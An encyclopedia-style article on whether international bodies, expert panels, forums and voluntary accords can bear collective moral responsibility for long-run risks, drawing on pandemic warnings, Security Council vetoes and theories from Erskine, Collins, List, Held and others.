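# Collective moral responsibility of international and multi-stakeholder bodies for long-run technological risks

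## Kinds of responsibility and the bodies in question

Collective moral responsibility is a group's responsibility for what it has done or ought to do, as distinct from the responsibility of its members. H. D. Lewis called the idea "barbarous" in 1948, and most writers on the subject are still debating whether it is possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005).

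Many international bodies that deal with dangerous technologies can advise, test or warn, but cannot make anyone obey, and the harm that concerns them may be decades away. Some are multi-stakeholder bodies, in which governments, firms, researchers or civil groups take part. If the harm happens anyway, it is unclear who should answer for it.

### A warning and what followed

A recent example comes from public health. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convened the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent monitor with fifteen members, who were political leaders, agency heads and experts. The Board's *A World at Risk* (September 2019) warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill millions of people and wipe out 5% of the world's economy, and asked for urgent action. A year later COVID-19 had killed close to a million people. The Board's *Press Statement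 on 'A World in Disorder'* (2020) attributed this partly to "a collective failure to take pandemic prevention, preparedness, and response seriously".

Heeding the Board might not have changed much, since the first known cases appeared in December 2019 and three months is very little time to build a public health system. But many other panels had come before it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states had requested, counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2009, which had made recommendations in 16 reports. Governments never carried out most of these recommendations, and the Panel described the member states' attitude as indifference. The Board's two co-chairs wrote in a foreword in The Elders' *COVID-19*, "Never before has the world been so clearly forewarned".

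The Board's job was to monitor and warn, and it did. It might still bear some responsibility if it didn't warn loudly enough or press the right people. But it had little power to influence them, and other people had chosen to make it that weak. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, a United Nations panel recommended that the General Assembly create a high-level council on health crises. A later task force preferred a time-limited reporting mechanism, which led to the creation of the Board.

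The members' own position is awkward because the Board stated that its findings were their views only, not those of their organisations, but some members had powers in their ordinary posts that they lacked on the Board. By September 2020, the members included the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, the Dutch minister for foreign trade and development cooperation and the principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. It is also possible that nobody is responsible. The Independent Panel concluded that "the world" had ignored the warnings, and it is far from obvious that the world is something one can blame.

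### Four senses of the word

It is hard to say whether the Board is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings and the answer may depend on which one is meant. Collins distinguishes three in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helps to bring it about, and calling it responsible in this sense is not a moral judgment. For example, air travel had grown fourfold since 1990 and helped COVID-19 reach 18 countries outside China by 30 January 2020, whether or not any airline or passenger did anything wrong.

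Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for something that has happened. Collins calls it retrospective responsibility and links it to attitudes such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. Governments that shelved the recommendations are candidates for blame. Candidates for praise include the doctors in Wuhan who noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, sent samples for testing and alerted the local authorities.

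Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent a future outcome. It need not follow from fault. In 2021 the Independent Panel called on the G7 countries to provide 60% of the US$19 billion needed that year for an international programme of vaccines, tests and treatments. It wanted a formula based on ability to pay. If the G7 countries had that duty, they had it because they were rich, and a G7 government that had done nothing wrong in 2019 would have had it too.

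Liability means having to bear the costs of a wrong, whether or not one is to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lays out the scheme of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose treatment is the classic one. In one of his arrangements, a whole group is liable for the fault of a few members. The law similarly makes parents pay for damage that their young children cause. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Hannah Arendt agreed with Feinberg on the central point that people can be liable for things they have not done, but cannot be guilty of them. Applying this to the pandemic requires a hypothetical rule, such as a treaty obliging any state whose officials concealed an outbreak to compensate its neighbours. Blameless taxpayers who had never heard of the concealment would then help to pay.

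Writers classify kinds of responsibility differently. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, lists five senses and groups liability with blameworthiness and accountability as backward-looking. There is good reason to treat liability separately here, because international bodies often have member states, and it is much easier to defend the claim that the members should pay than the claim that they are guilty.

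The political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes accountability, which means having to answer for an outcome or facing sanctions for it, from responsibility, which means having contributed to it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that responsibility needs to track accountability. Between states, one can easily exist without the other. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the global level lacks mechanisms, such as elections, through which citizens can hold a national government to account.

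Distinguishing these senses of responsibility makes the Independent Panel's findings look less odd. The Panel called the pandemic the result of "a massive failure", said that it did not intend to assign blame, and then gave governments and agencies a long list of things to do. It was tracing causes and assigning duties, while leaving open the backward-looking question of whether anyone was to blame.

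### What a body can do without force

Coercive power is the ability to force compliance through penalties, sanctions or physical force. The Board had none, and WHO had very little. WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which raises an alarm but compels nobody to act. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that provides for this declaration, place legally binding duties on states, but in 2020 the Board was still asking for a mechanism to assess whether states complied.

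A body in this position can still investigate, publish and set standards. WHO did the first two in the early weeks of the pandemic. On 3 January 2020 it asked China to verify the reports from Wuhan, and on 5 January it alerted every government to the cluster of cases. Its first mission reached the city on 20 January, after its country office had got the Chinese authorities to agree to a visit. The standards are in the Regulations, which list the core capacities a country should have for dealing with an outbreak. Countries had to score themselves against this list, and the global average was 64 out of 100.

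Certifying is a stronger version of the same thing, since an outsider vouches for the result. The nearest equivalent was a voluntary scheme of external evaluations, which 98 countries had undergone by 2021. The Independent Panel found that neither these evaluations nor the other rankings of preparedness predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. Certification can therefore do harm, because a good score can reassure a government that is poorly prepared.

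The power to convene matters because states will often do their part only if they are confident that others will do theirs. Collins argues that an international organisation can supply the meetings and mechanisms that make such confidence possible. It can also grant or withhold approval, though how much that approval is worth is disputed. The international relations scholar Frances Harbour, as Collins reports, counts the power to lend legitimacy as a reason to treat such organisations as moral agents. But she examined six humanitarian interventions and found none in which states had based their decisions on an organisation's evaluation. The sample is small, and all six cases concern war, where governments guard their freedom of action most closely.

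### Four types of body

An intergovernmental organisation, such as WHO, is a body that states create by agreement. Its members are states, and it has a permanent staff. The founding agreement sets out the organisation's purpose and how it operates, and the organisation keeps its identity when its officials change.

An expert panel is a group of people chosen for their knowledge or standing, usually to assess a danger and report on it. One example is the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which was multi-stakeholder because its members included both officials and the heads of foundations and academies.

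A forum for dialogue brings governments or other parties together to talk and sometimes to issue declarations. The G20, a group of large economies, is the best-known example. Collins does not count it as an intergovernmental organisation, because her definition requires a permanent secretariat, staff or headquarters.

In a voluntary accord, firms make commitments to a government without being required to by statute. In July 2023, for instance, seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. Such an accord may involve no organisation, only a text and the parties to it.

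These types overlap. Two intergovernmental organisations convened the Board and their heads appointed its members, although it worked independently of both. The type still matters for responsibility, because it affects whether a body will be around to answer for its actions. WHO will presumably exist in thirty years, but the Board will not, because its mandate ends this year. For that reason, the Board called for a permanent monitor to follow it in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), which also reported that the world was no safer from pandemics than a decade earlier.

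### Long-run technological risks and the problem of many hands

Although a pandemic like COVID-19 is not a technology, it is a useful comparison because people could see it coming and no one was in charge of stopping it. Long-run technological risks share those features and have some of their own. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe the paradox that new technology gives people increasing control over nature and society, and in doing so seems to create risks they can hardly control.

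Many people can contribute to a single AI project. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* gives the example of a team that trains its model on data others collected, builds on a model others trained, and runs the result on rented infrastructure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a trained model combines all these contributions in a single artefact, so when something goes wrong, only the model is visible.

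The delays are also long. Nearly all the Board's members were still in public life when the pandemic arrived. But if a harm takes thirty years to appear, the officials who could have acted will have retired, and a panel with a fixed term will have closed.

The evidence also tends to be limited. SARS infected 8,096 people in 2003 and killed 774. Experts learned from it, before COVID-19, that a similar virus would be much deadlier if people could pass it on before they had symptoms. A new technology may have no such precedent, which would make it hard to say what a careful body should have expected.

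Finally, some of the harm may be irreversible. Compensation and learning from mistakes assume that people will survive to be compensated and to do better next time. If they don't, assigning blame afterwards is of little use, and what matters most is who had the duty to prevent the harm.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contribute a little to an outcome. Thompson set it out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about decisions in the modern state. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies to organisations the view that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was among its causes and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

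In a large organisation, each condition gives officials an excuse. They can say that someone else would have done the same thing, that nobody told them, or that they had no choice. Thompson thinks these excuses are weaker than they look. If "someone else would have done it" clears one person, it clears everyone else too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no defence for someone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who plead that they had no choice usually had a choice between unpleasant options. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Somebody in each government decided how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic, even if we can't identify an official who caused the death toll.

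This gets further than one might expect, but Thompson concedes that even when every individual has received their due share of blame, the harm can still look far larger than all their faults combined. Some philosophers respond by blaming the group itself. Van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem as arising when it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. That definition assumes an answer to the question in dispute for a body like the Board, so Thompson's looser version is the better starting point.

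Judging a particular body's responsibility requires answering several questions in the right order. If the Board is not an agent, for example, there is no point in asking whether it should apologise, although its members and founders may still bear considerable responsibility.

1. Is the body a moral agent, able to weigh moral reasons and act on them, or only a name for a set of people or governments?
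2. What could it have done with the powers it had, and what could it have foreseen at the time?
3. Who authorised it, in the sense of giving it the right to act in their name, and does that make them answerable for what it did?
4. How does responsibility divide among member states, officials, firms and staff?
5. What response is fitting: blame, repair of the damage, reform of the body, or some mixture of these?

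## Deciding whether a body can be responsible at all

People who say that WHO reacted too slowly to COVID-19 may be speaking loosely about its officials and member governments, or they may mean that WHO itself did something and can answer for it. The literal reading needs a defence, because an organisation has no brain of its own and does nothing unless some person acts.

Defenders of collective moral responsibility have mostly set out conditions that an organisation must meet to count as responsible. These conditions vary, so a body can meet one writer's set but not another's.

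### Four sets of conditions

The philosopher Peter French, whose work shaped much of the modern debate, distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an aggregate is merely a collection of people, such as the passengers on a bus, while a conglomerate is an organisation whose identity is more than the sum of its members' identities. French told them apart by what he called an internal decision structure. He looked for procedures that let the group choose a course of action rationally, roles that give certain people specific powers, and standards of conduct that the group enforces on its members and that are stricter than those for the general public.

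French also argued from language. Some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment", can be true of a group but never of a person. This is weak evidence of agency. A crowd can disperse and a single person cannot, but that does not make the crowd an agent.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, took the idea into world politics. Erskine (2001), in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents*, pointed out that a call to rescue distant strangers means little until someone identifies who is able to respond to it. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, lists five features of what she calls an institutional moral agent:

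- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a policy that some or all of its members do not favour, and that lets the group examine its reasons;
- a way of turning decisions into action;
- an identity over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

Erskine thinks most states, transnational corporations and non-governmental organisations can be morally responsible. She thinks intergovernmental organisations can be too, "at least transiently", a phrase that reflects her view of the Security Council's veto. She does not require consciousness. On her account, an organisation can have duties even though it cannot suffer and nobody owes it anything for its own sake.

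In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List draws on a theory he developed with Philip Pettit. According to the theory, an agent has something that works as beliefs about the world and something that works as goals, and it can pursue the goals in light of the beliefs. A dog meets these conditions, but people don't hold dogs morally responsible. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control which option it takes.

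List argues that group agents are real because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing aims to them. This argument works less well for a small panel that meets twice a year and publishes a report, because an outsider could explain nearly everything the panel does by looking at its members.

Collins sets a lower bar, with three conditions. First, each member is committed, perhaps only tacitly, to going along with the results of the group's decision procedure. Second, the procedure depends on what members say and how they vote, but it reaches decisions differently from how any member would alone. Third, what members do to carry out a decision counts as the group's action as well as their own. Her example is a teacher who doesn't believe evolutionary theory but teaches it because the state has put it in the curriculum, so the teacher's own beliefs would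 not explain the lesson.

Five friends at the beach deciding where to have lunch can pass this test. They may even agree on pizza that none of them wants, because each is trying to please the others. If that is enough, an informal forum such as the G20 might qualify too. By contrast, Erskine finds it problematic in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* to say that looser associations can bear moral responsibilities, though she accepts that formal organisations can.

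Collins adds that a group is a moral agent only if its members are free to put moral reasons into the procedure and the group has the minimal means to deliberate on them. She compares a group that shuts such reasons out to a psychopath, who is rational but amoral. In her example, a committee member raises a point outside the committee's remit, and the committee cannot act on it because its constitution doesn't let it consider the point.

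Suppose a treaty creates a technical body, such as a laboratory, to measure the toxicity of new compounds and forbids it to discuss whether anyone should make them. The laboratory would be an agent by Collins's standard but perhaps not a moral agent, in which case nobody could blame it for keeping quiet. She allows that the founders may be to blame instead. They should be, because otherwise states could shield any organisation from blame by giving it a narrow mandate. List proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible, but no regulator has authority over the states that create international bodies.

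The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board probably passes Collins's test, because it published findings as a board and existed to press governments to save lives. It does worse on Erskine's list, since it could do little with its decisions except publish them, and its identity over time ends with its mandate. A voluntary accord that consists only of a text and its signatories has no procedure and fails every version of the test, as does "the international community".

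### Three votes on a warning

Most of these accounts rely on the claim that a group can hold a view of its own. To see how this might work, suppose a three-member body must issue a warning if and only if a system is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. The members vote as follows:

| Member | Is the system dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Should the body issue a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
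| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments are not. The body's rule is that it should warn exactly when the system is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Majorities accept that the system is dangerous and that its safeguards are inadequate, but a majority denies that the body should warn.

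The body therefore cannot adopt the majority view on every question. If it votes only on whether to warn, it will stay silent without having settled why. If it instead votes on the two premises and accepts what follows, it will issue a warning that two of its three members think unjustified, but it will have reasons it can defend in public.

The body's decision on the warning can change even when no member's view on the warning does. Suppose that C reconsiders and votes as B does, that the system is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate. A still wants a warning, and B and C still oppose it. But only A now thinks the safeguards inadequate, so that premise fails and the body stays silent, reversing its earlier decision. The body's view on the warning is therefore not a summary of its members' views on the warning.

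List explains that a group's views can depend entirely on its members' views even if their views on a particular issue don't determine the group's view on that issue. He and Pettit have a formal proof of this general result. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view. That would happen here if the rule had a third premise, say that a warning would come in time to help, and each member rejected a different premise. All three premises would pass by 2 to 1, but no member would want the warning.

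This is a good reason to ask the body, and not only its members, why it issued the warning, but it does not prove that the body is a moral agent. A spreadsheet that applied the same rule to the same votes would produce the same result, and nobody would blame the spreadsheet. The example doesn't show whether the body, unlike a spreadsheet, can notice that a result is odd, reopen the question and change the rule.

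It also doesn't clear the members of responsibility, since they chose the rule or at least agreed to work under it. B could even have stopped the warning by voting insincerely that the system was safe, which would have left only one vote out of three for the premise that it was unsafe. When members can foresee the result and change it like this, the body's view starts to look like theirs again.

Finally, the example depends on voting, whereas many expert panels negotiate a text until everyone can accept it. The argument about these panels needs a different basis, such as Collins's example of friends and their pizza.

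### The objection that organisations are tools of states

The members of an intergovernmental organisation are states, which are already groups. Collins thinks that one agent can belong to another, and that at least some of these organisations meet her conditions. On joining, each state agrees to abide by most of the organisation's decisions. The organisation has its own decision procedure, often negotiation until members reach consensus, and it allocates tasks to them. Purposes such as keeping the peace encourage members to raise moral reasons.

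Collins quotes several writers who doubt that international organisations have much agency of their own. The international lawyer James Crawford observed that organisations, unlike states, have only the powers they have been expressly or implicitly given. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, wrote that they can decide only if their member states agree and act only if those states follow through. Chris Brown, an international relations theorist, argued that when the Security Council authorises something, its members are calculating their interests and the Council is not exercising moral judgment.

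Crawford's point limits what an organisation can be responsible for, but an organisation with limited powers can still misuse them, just as a person can. Collins cites the same work by Crawford to show that international law treats these organisations as agents.

Her reply to worries like Evans's is that individuals face similar constraints. People who make a decision today rely on their later selves to carry it out, owe their characters partly to those who raised them, and find much of the world beyond their power. The comparison is strained because foreign governments, unlike a person's later self, are separate agents with elections to win. Collins expects this response and answers that firms and states depend on their members in the same way, so anyone who rejects international organisations on this ground must reject every group agent, a conclusion some people will gladly accept.

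Her better argument is that organisations can change what states do. They can reassure governments that others will do their part, and they can also make decisions themselves when states agree in advance on a procedure for settling many later questions. One of her examples is WHO, which decides by majority. No single state, not even the United States, can be sure of getting the decision it wants, so members often end up doing things they would not otherwise have done.

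This shows that an organisation need not be the tool of any one state. It might still be the tool of all of them together, and Collins accepts that states jointly decide how far its powers reach. But calling it a tool explains very little when states with conflicting aims have to operate it through an agreed procedure, because it can then do things that none of them wanted, as the three votes showed.

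Collins answers Brown's complaint about motives by requiring only that members be permitted to raise moral reasons, not that they do so often or sincerely. Similarly, a person who can think about right and wrong but thinks only of his own advantage is still a moral agent. However, this requirement is so weak that an organisation could meet it even if no delegate had ever made a moral argument there.

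It also matters which part of an organisation is meant. WHO's staff, for example, alerted governments in January 2020, while its assembly of member states adopts resolutions. *Are international organizations agents in their own right?* (Cupać, 2025) describes a long line of research that finds agency mainly in the staff, whose expertise and working culture can lead them away from what governments want. Writers on the UN's failures in Rwanda and at Srebrenica have similarly pointed to its structure and culture.

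*Member-dominated international organizations as actors* (Gehring and Urbanski, 2023) argues that a body can be an actor even if its member states dominate it. Its members must pool resources, such as a common fund or the right to regulate something, and authorise the organisation to use them. Its decisions must also be more than a simple compromise between what the members wanted. Both conditions are matters of degree, so the account can accommodate organisations with limited money and independence, but it is harder to apply when assigning blame requires a yes-or-no answer.

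### The veto dispute

The Security Council is the hardest case. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, but any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. Suppose that B, in the three-member body, had a veto and used it to block the warning. The body would have found that the system was dangerous and its safeguards inadequate, yet issued no warning. It is unclear whether the body would then have failed or temporarily stopped being something that can succeed or fail.

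Erskine (2004) cautioned in *Blood on the UN's hands* that the UN should be described as a moral agent only with great care and some qualification. One reason, which Cupać sets out, is the veto. Under majority voting, the Security Council can adopt a policy that some of its members oppose, so it has a will distinct from theirs. A veto in effect replaces majority voting with a requirement of unanimity. Erskine holds that a unanimous decision only repeats what each member already wanted, which leaves no separate will to praise or blame. On this view, the Council is a moral agent at some times and not at others.

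This puts the blame where many people would put it anyway. In 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine. The American ambassador criticised Russia rather than the Council, saying that a permanent member that uses its veto to defend its own aggression "loses moral authority" (quoted in Peters, *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto*).

But it is doubtful that a body lacks a will of its own just because its decisions must be unanimous. Governments that need unanimity often settle on a text that none of them would have written, and Collins's friends unanimously chose a lunch that none of them wanted. It also seems odd that a body could lose its moral agency whenever any one of five governments refuses to cooperate.

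Cupać thinks the Council's agency persists. She relies on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, which people make together and no party can cancel alone. If John and Alice agree to go shopping and Alice turns back halfway without a word, John is entitled to object, even if neither of them wanted to go. Gilbert calls the pair a plural subject, meaning they have committed themselves to doing something as one body. She sees no reason why larger, more formal groups can't be plural subjects too.

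Cupać distinguishes two levels of commitment in the Security Council. In the UN Charter of 1945, states made a basic commitment to have a Council with a certain membership, task and voting rule. Each resolution is a further commitment that derives from it. Governments that vote against a resolution are also committed to it, because they accepted the voting rule. When the United States invaded Iraq, it argued in detail that it was complying with Resolution 1441, as a state would if it owed the other members an explanation. It did not claim a right to violate the resolution. A veto prevents a new resolution but leaves the Charter in place, so the Council still exists as an agent. It has failed at its task and may deserve blame along with the state that cast the veto.

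Cupać also has linguistic evidence. Every resolution names the Council as its grammatical subject and continues with paragraphs that each begin with a verb. She used automated text analysis to extract these verbs from 2,431 resolutions from 1949 to 2018. Of the 146 different verbs she found, the most frequent were "decide" (4,630 times), "request" (3,585) and "recall" (3,574). "Condemn" occurred 816 times, "grieve" 22 times and "outrage" three times. The Council was most often "concerned" in the mid-1990s, when ethnic conflicts surged. She argues that governments cannot take a formal decision in the Council without first wording it as something the Council does.

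On its own, this wording shows very little about agency. Every resolution follows the same template, so the verbs will describe a Council that decides and grieves whether or not the Council is an agent. The Iraq case is better evidence than all 146 verbs, because a powerful government made an effort to reconcile its conduct with an earlier text, although it may only have wanted to keep its allies. Cupać's theory, however, rests on the joint commitments and not on the vocabulary that expresses them. Gilbert holds that groups can have emotions without being conscious. In her view, a group can feel guilt if its members jointly commit to expressing it as a body, whatever any of them feels personally.

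A more serious problem is that joint commitments are easy to make. Two people shopping together form a plural subject, and so, Cupać suggests, do the parties to a bilateral treaty. In principle, a Council that only expressed emotions would qualify too. Being a plural subject therefore cannot be enough to show that the Council can weigh moral reasons or that it had any choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats whether Gilbert's plural subject can deserve blame as a further question. It is also unclear that a veto violates the basic commitment, as Cupać believes, because the Charter that gave the Council its task also gave five states the right to block it.

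A position between these two seems better than either: a veto may excuse the Council for not adopting a particular resolution while leaving it answerable for whatever it could still do. This applies a distinction Erskine herself draws between being a moral agent and being free to act on a particular occasion. In her example, a soldier with a gun to her own head shoots a civilian under orders. We might excuse the soldier, but she is still a moral agent. Two days after Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council voted to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly, a procedural decision that no member could veto. Erskine could say that the Council regained its agency when majority voting applied, but it is simpler to suppose that it remained an agent throughout.

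The dispute applies to many bodies besides the Security Council, because working by consensus gives every member something close to a veto. If the need for unanimity removes agency, many advisory bodies are hardly ever moral agents. If it only supplies an excuse, they are moral agents that often have an excuse, but the excuse holds only if they could do nothing without agreement. That may not be true, since a chair who can't get one member to accept a joint statement may still be able to publish the evidence.

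### Individuals and legal persons

Some philosophers reject group responsibility altogether. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, argued that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are". He accepted that people often act as they do because they belong to a group, and sometimes act deliberately for its benefit. But he thought that claims about a group's responsibility need analysis, and that each person should get credit or blame in proportion to their contribution.

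Narveson could easily explain the three votes. He could say that three people issued a warning through a rule they had accepted, and that there is no fourth party to consider. Dividing the responsibility among them is harder. B voted for one premise and against the other, and opposed the warning itself. One could argue for giving B a third of the responsibility, half as much as A, or none.

Individual shares of blame may also add up to less than the wrong seems to call for. List, who believes in group agents, warns against assigning the remainder to the group for that reason alone. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human being is much to blame, but that does not make the hurricane blameworthy. Assigning blame to a group requires first showing that it has the capacities for responsibility.

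Some sceptics doubt that a group can have intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. S. Downie held that blame requires a faulty moral decision, which only individuals can make, and Matthew Baddorf argues that groups lack minds because they lack conscious experience. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Smiley replies that the demand for group intentions belongs to one particular, Kantian notion of moral responsibility, and she proposes another that she thinks suits corporations, clubs and nation states. Mukherji (2025), in *The moral status of institutional negligence*, argues that institutions can be blameworthy for negligence even when they meant no harm. A body that deals with long-run risks is more likely to overlook a possible disaster through negligence than to cause one deliberately.

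The objection about control is harder to answer. A group might have a procedure, goals and a place for moral argument while its members still control everything it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that List and Pettit never explain what it would be for a group to control its own actions. They say only that the question is no more serious for groups than for individuals. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver have since tried to explain such control in terms of responding to reasons. On this approach, a secretariat has at least some control of its own if it would change its advice in the face of good evidence, whoever held the senior posts, but very little if it repeats whatever its largest donor prefers.

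A body may not need to be a moral agent to be responsible. Fleming (2017), in *Moral agents and legal persons*, contrasts two theories of why states can be responsible. The "agential" theory, which dominates in philosophy, political theory and international relations, is that states are moral agents much like human beings. The "functional" theory, which prevails in international law, is that states are legal persons that act through individuals, much as a client acts through a lawyer. Fleming recommends the functional theory partly because it avoids the usual objections to corporate moral agency. He suggests that states can be "moral principals", parties on whose behalf others act. The theory also helps explain why international law does not hold states criminally responsible.

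Fleming writes about states, but the reasoning extends to any organisation with legal personality. If such an organisation's inspectors carelessly certify an unsafe plant, it could owe compensation without anyone having to prove that it has a mind. Domestic law offers a parallel. List reports a referee's observation that private law judges negligence by an objective standard, so an AI system that could not respond to moral reasons might still be legally responsible.

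The functional theory is most useful for liability. It does less to justify resentment, which makes most sense towards someone who could have listened to reasons and didn't. It also offers little help with the weakest bodies. A treaty organisation usually has a budget that could cover compensation, but a panel of volunteers with a two-year mandate may have neither legal personality nor money. Anyone seeking compensation for such a panel's mistakes would have to turn to its members or to the governments that appointed them.

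## Groups that have no decision procedure

People often blame groups that would fail even the weakest of these tests for agency. Erskine notes that Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General, said "the international community" was "guilty of sins of omission" over the genocide in Rwanda. The UN's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, which Collins quotes, held "the international community as a whole" responsible alongside the Security Council, the UN Secretariat and others. Collins thinks the Council and the Secretariat can bear responsibility but the international community cannot, because it is a collection of states with no decision procedure.

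Humanity is not an agent because it is an unorganised group, meaning a set of people or organisations with no shared decision procedure. Collins finds it harder to classify groups whose members share a goal and respond to one another as they pursue it, such as the West or the oil lobby, but she concludes that they are not agents either, because such a group cannot intend anything that its members don't already intend. The AI industry is at best a group of this kind, and its firms also compete. A trade association with a board and a voting rule might be an agent, but it would not be the whole industry, since some firms would stay out of it.

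### Held's bystanders

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her cases, a subway passenger strangles another while the rest watch. None of the bystanders could stop the attacker alone, but a few together almost certainly could. Held argued that they can be responsible for doing nothing, even though they are strangers with no way of making decisions as a group.

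Erskine sets out Held's conditions for holding a group with no decision procedure responsible for failing to help. Someone must be in dire need of rescue, and the bystanders must be able to help together but not separately. The right action must be obvious and its likely result clearly good. The bystanders must also be able to carry it out without first discussing it or arranging who does what.

Held made a second claim about cases in which the last condition fails. Three strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. They need to move several beams to reach him, and each beam takes all three to lift. Each proposes a different plan, they argue, and he dies, although any of the plans would have saved him. Held blames them for failing to adopt some method of deciding which plan to follow, not for failing to move the beams.

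Erskine thinks this is too lenient. If any plan was better than none, each stranger should have given up their own plan and helped with someone else's. She also doubts that they had time to become an organised group while a man was bleeding to death. But she finds the argument more convincing when the bystanders are states. In an international crisis, a bad plan can be worse than no plan, so governments need to deliberate, and they often have months or years to set up a way of doing so.

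Long-run technological risks usually leave even more time than the crises Erskine has in mind. It is much less clear that they meet Held's other condition, that the need for action is obvious.

### Risks on which experts disagree

Held required that the action be "obvious to the reasonable person". Schmid, who also thinks strangers can be collectively to blame, requires that they have practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. These requirements are reasonable for strangers on a subway train, but if they apply everywhere, nobody can blame an unorganised group for neglecting a danger that no one yet knows how to handle.

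In *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, Doan objects to the examples philosophers usually use to discuss collective inaction. He begins with the last episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which four friends watch a carjacking, joke about the victim and go to prison under a law that requires bystanders to help. He says that in most philosophical examples, as in this one, the victim is helpless, the bystanders had no part in causing the problem, and a single joint action would solve it at little risk. He then imagines the same friends living ordinary lives that depend on fossil fuels, knowing the harm this does and joking about it. When a neighbour complains that they are doing nothing, a police officer tells him to come back when he has a clear solution.

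Doan thinks the officer's answer is unacceptable because it would mean people never have a duty to work out solutions to hard problems, even ones they helped to cause. He also says those who favour the requirement have never properly defended it.

Doan's objection works better against the philosopher Tracy Isaacs than against Held's second claim. Isaacs holds that strangers acquire a collective obligation only once a solution has "come into focus", which does seem to excuse everyone who never looked for one. Held's second claim requires only that it be obvious that something should be done. Doan himself quotes her remark that someone may think it obvious that a political system needs changing without knowing how to change it. In that case, she says, he may consider himself responsible for his group's failure to become one that can decide.

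Disagreement among experts about a technology's risks can make the right remedy unclear while making it obvious that someone should investigate. Suppose half of them think a new technology has a 10% chance of killing a million people and the other half think it has no chance. A government that cannot tell who is right might reasonably put the chance at 5%, which amounts to 50,000 expected deaths. That may not be enough to justify banning a useful technology, but it clearly justifies paying for research to settle the question.

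This argument has limits. A few experts may be worried about each of dozens of possible dangers, and nobody can investigate them all thoroughly. Research can also be dangerous, for example if it shows people how to make a weapon. The case for organising is therefore strongest when many experts are worried or their evidence is good, and when the first steps require few resources and are easy to reverse.

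Doan would rather study how people come to solve such problems than look for better conditions for blame. His example is the Common Ground Collective, which three people founded in New Orleans on 5 September 2005, days after Hurricane Katrina. It had about fifty members within a week and several hundred within months, and it set up health clinics and a centre for distributing supplies while official relief was failing. The founders worked out their own plan as they went along, drawing on what earlier movements had learned.

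The example shows that people can organise before they have a solution. It is less helpful for deciding whom to blame when nobody organises. The founders could also see the flooded streets around them, whereas a risk thirty years away gives people much less to respond to. The work began with three people, and if there was a duty to start the collective, it seems more natural to assign it to them than to the population of New Orleans.

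### Whether a group can have a duty to become an agent

Someone might still argue that the group itself has the duty. Humanity could become an agent by setting up a decision procedure, and could then deal with dangers that it cannot deal with now. Perhaps, then, it has a duty to become one.

Collins replies with a dilemma, which she applies to "the affluent" and their supposed duty to end poverty. If becoming an agent is an action, only an agent can perform it, so the affluent would have to be an agent before they became one. If it is not an action, it is something that might happen to the affluent, and nobody can have a duty that something merely happen to them. Either way, the affluent have no duty to become an agent.

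The dilemma depends on the premise that only agents can act or have duties. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe rejects this premise and argues that some obligations fall on everyone together. A common objection is that "ought" implies "can", and humanity can't do anything because it isn't an agent. Wringe (2020) answers that the objection uses the wrong version of the principle. People can do something together that none of them does separately, even if no further agent does it. For example, four neighbours can carry a piano upstairs without forming an organisation.

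*Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher) defends a related idea, that unorganised people capable of joint action can have a duty together. On this view, the duty belongs neither to a group agent nor to each person alone. This seems to describe the subway passengers well, but it is harder to apply to eight billion people, most of whom will never communicate with each other.

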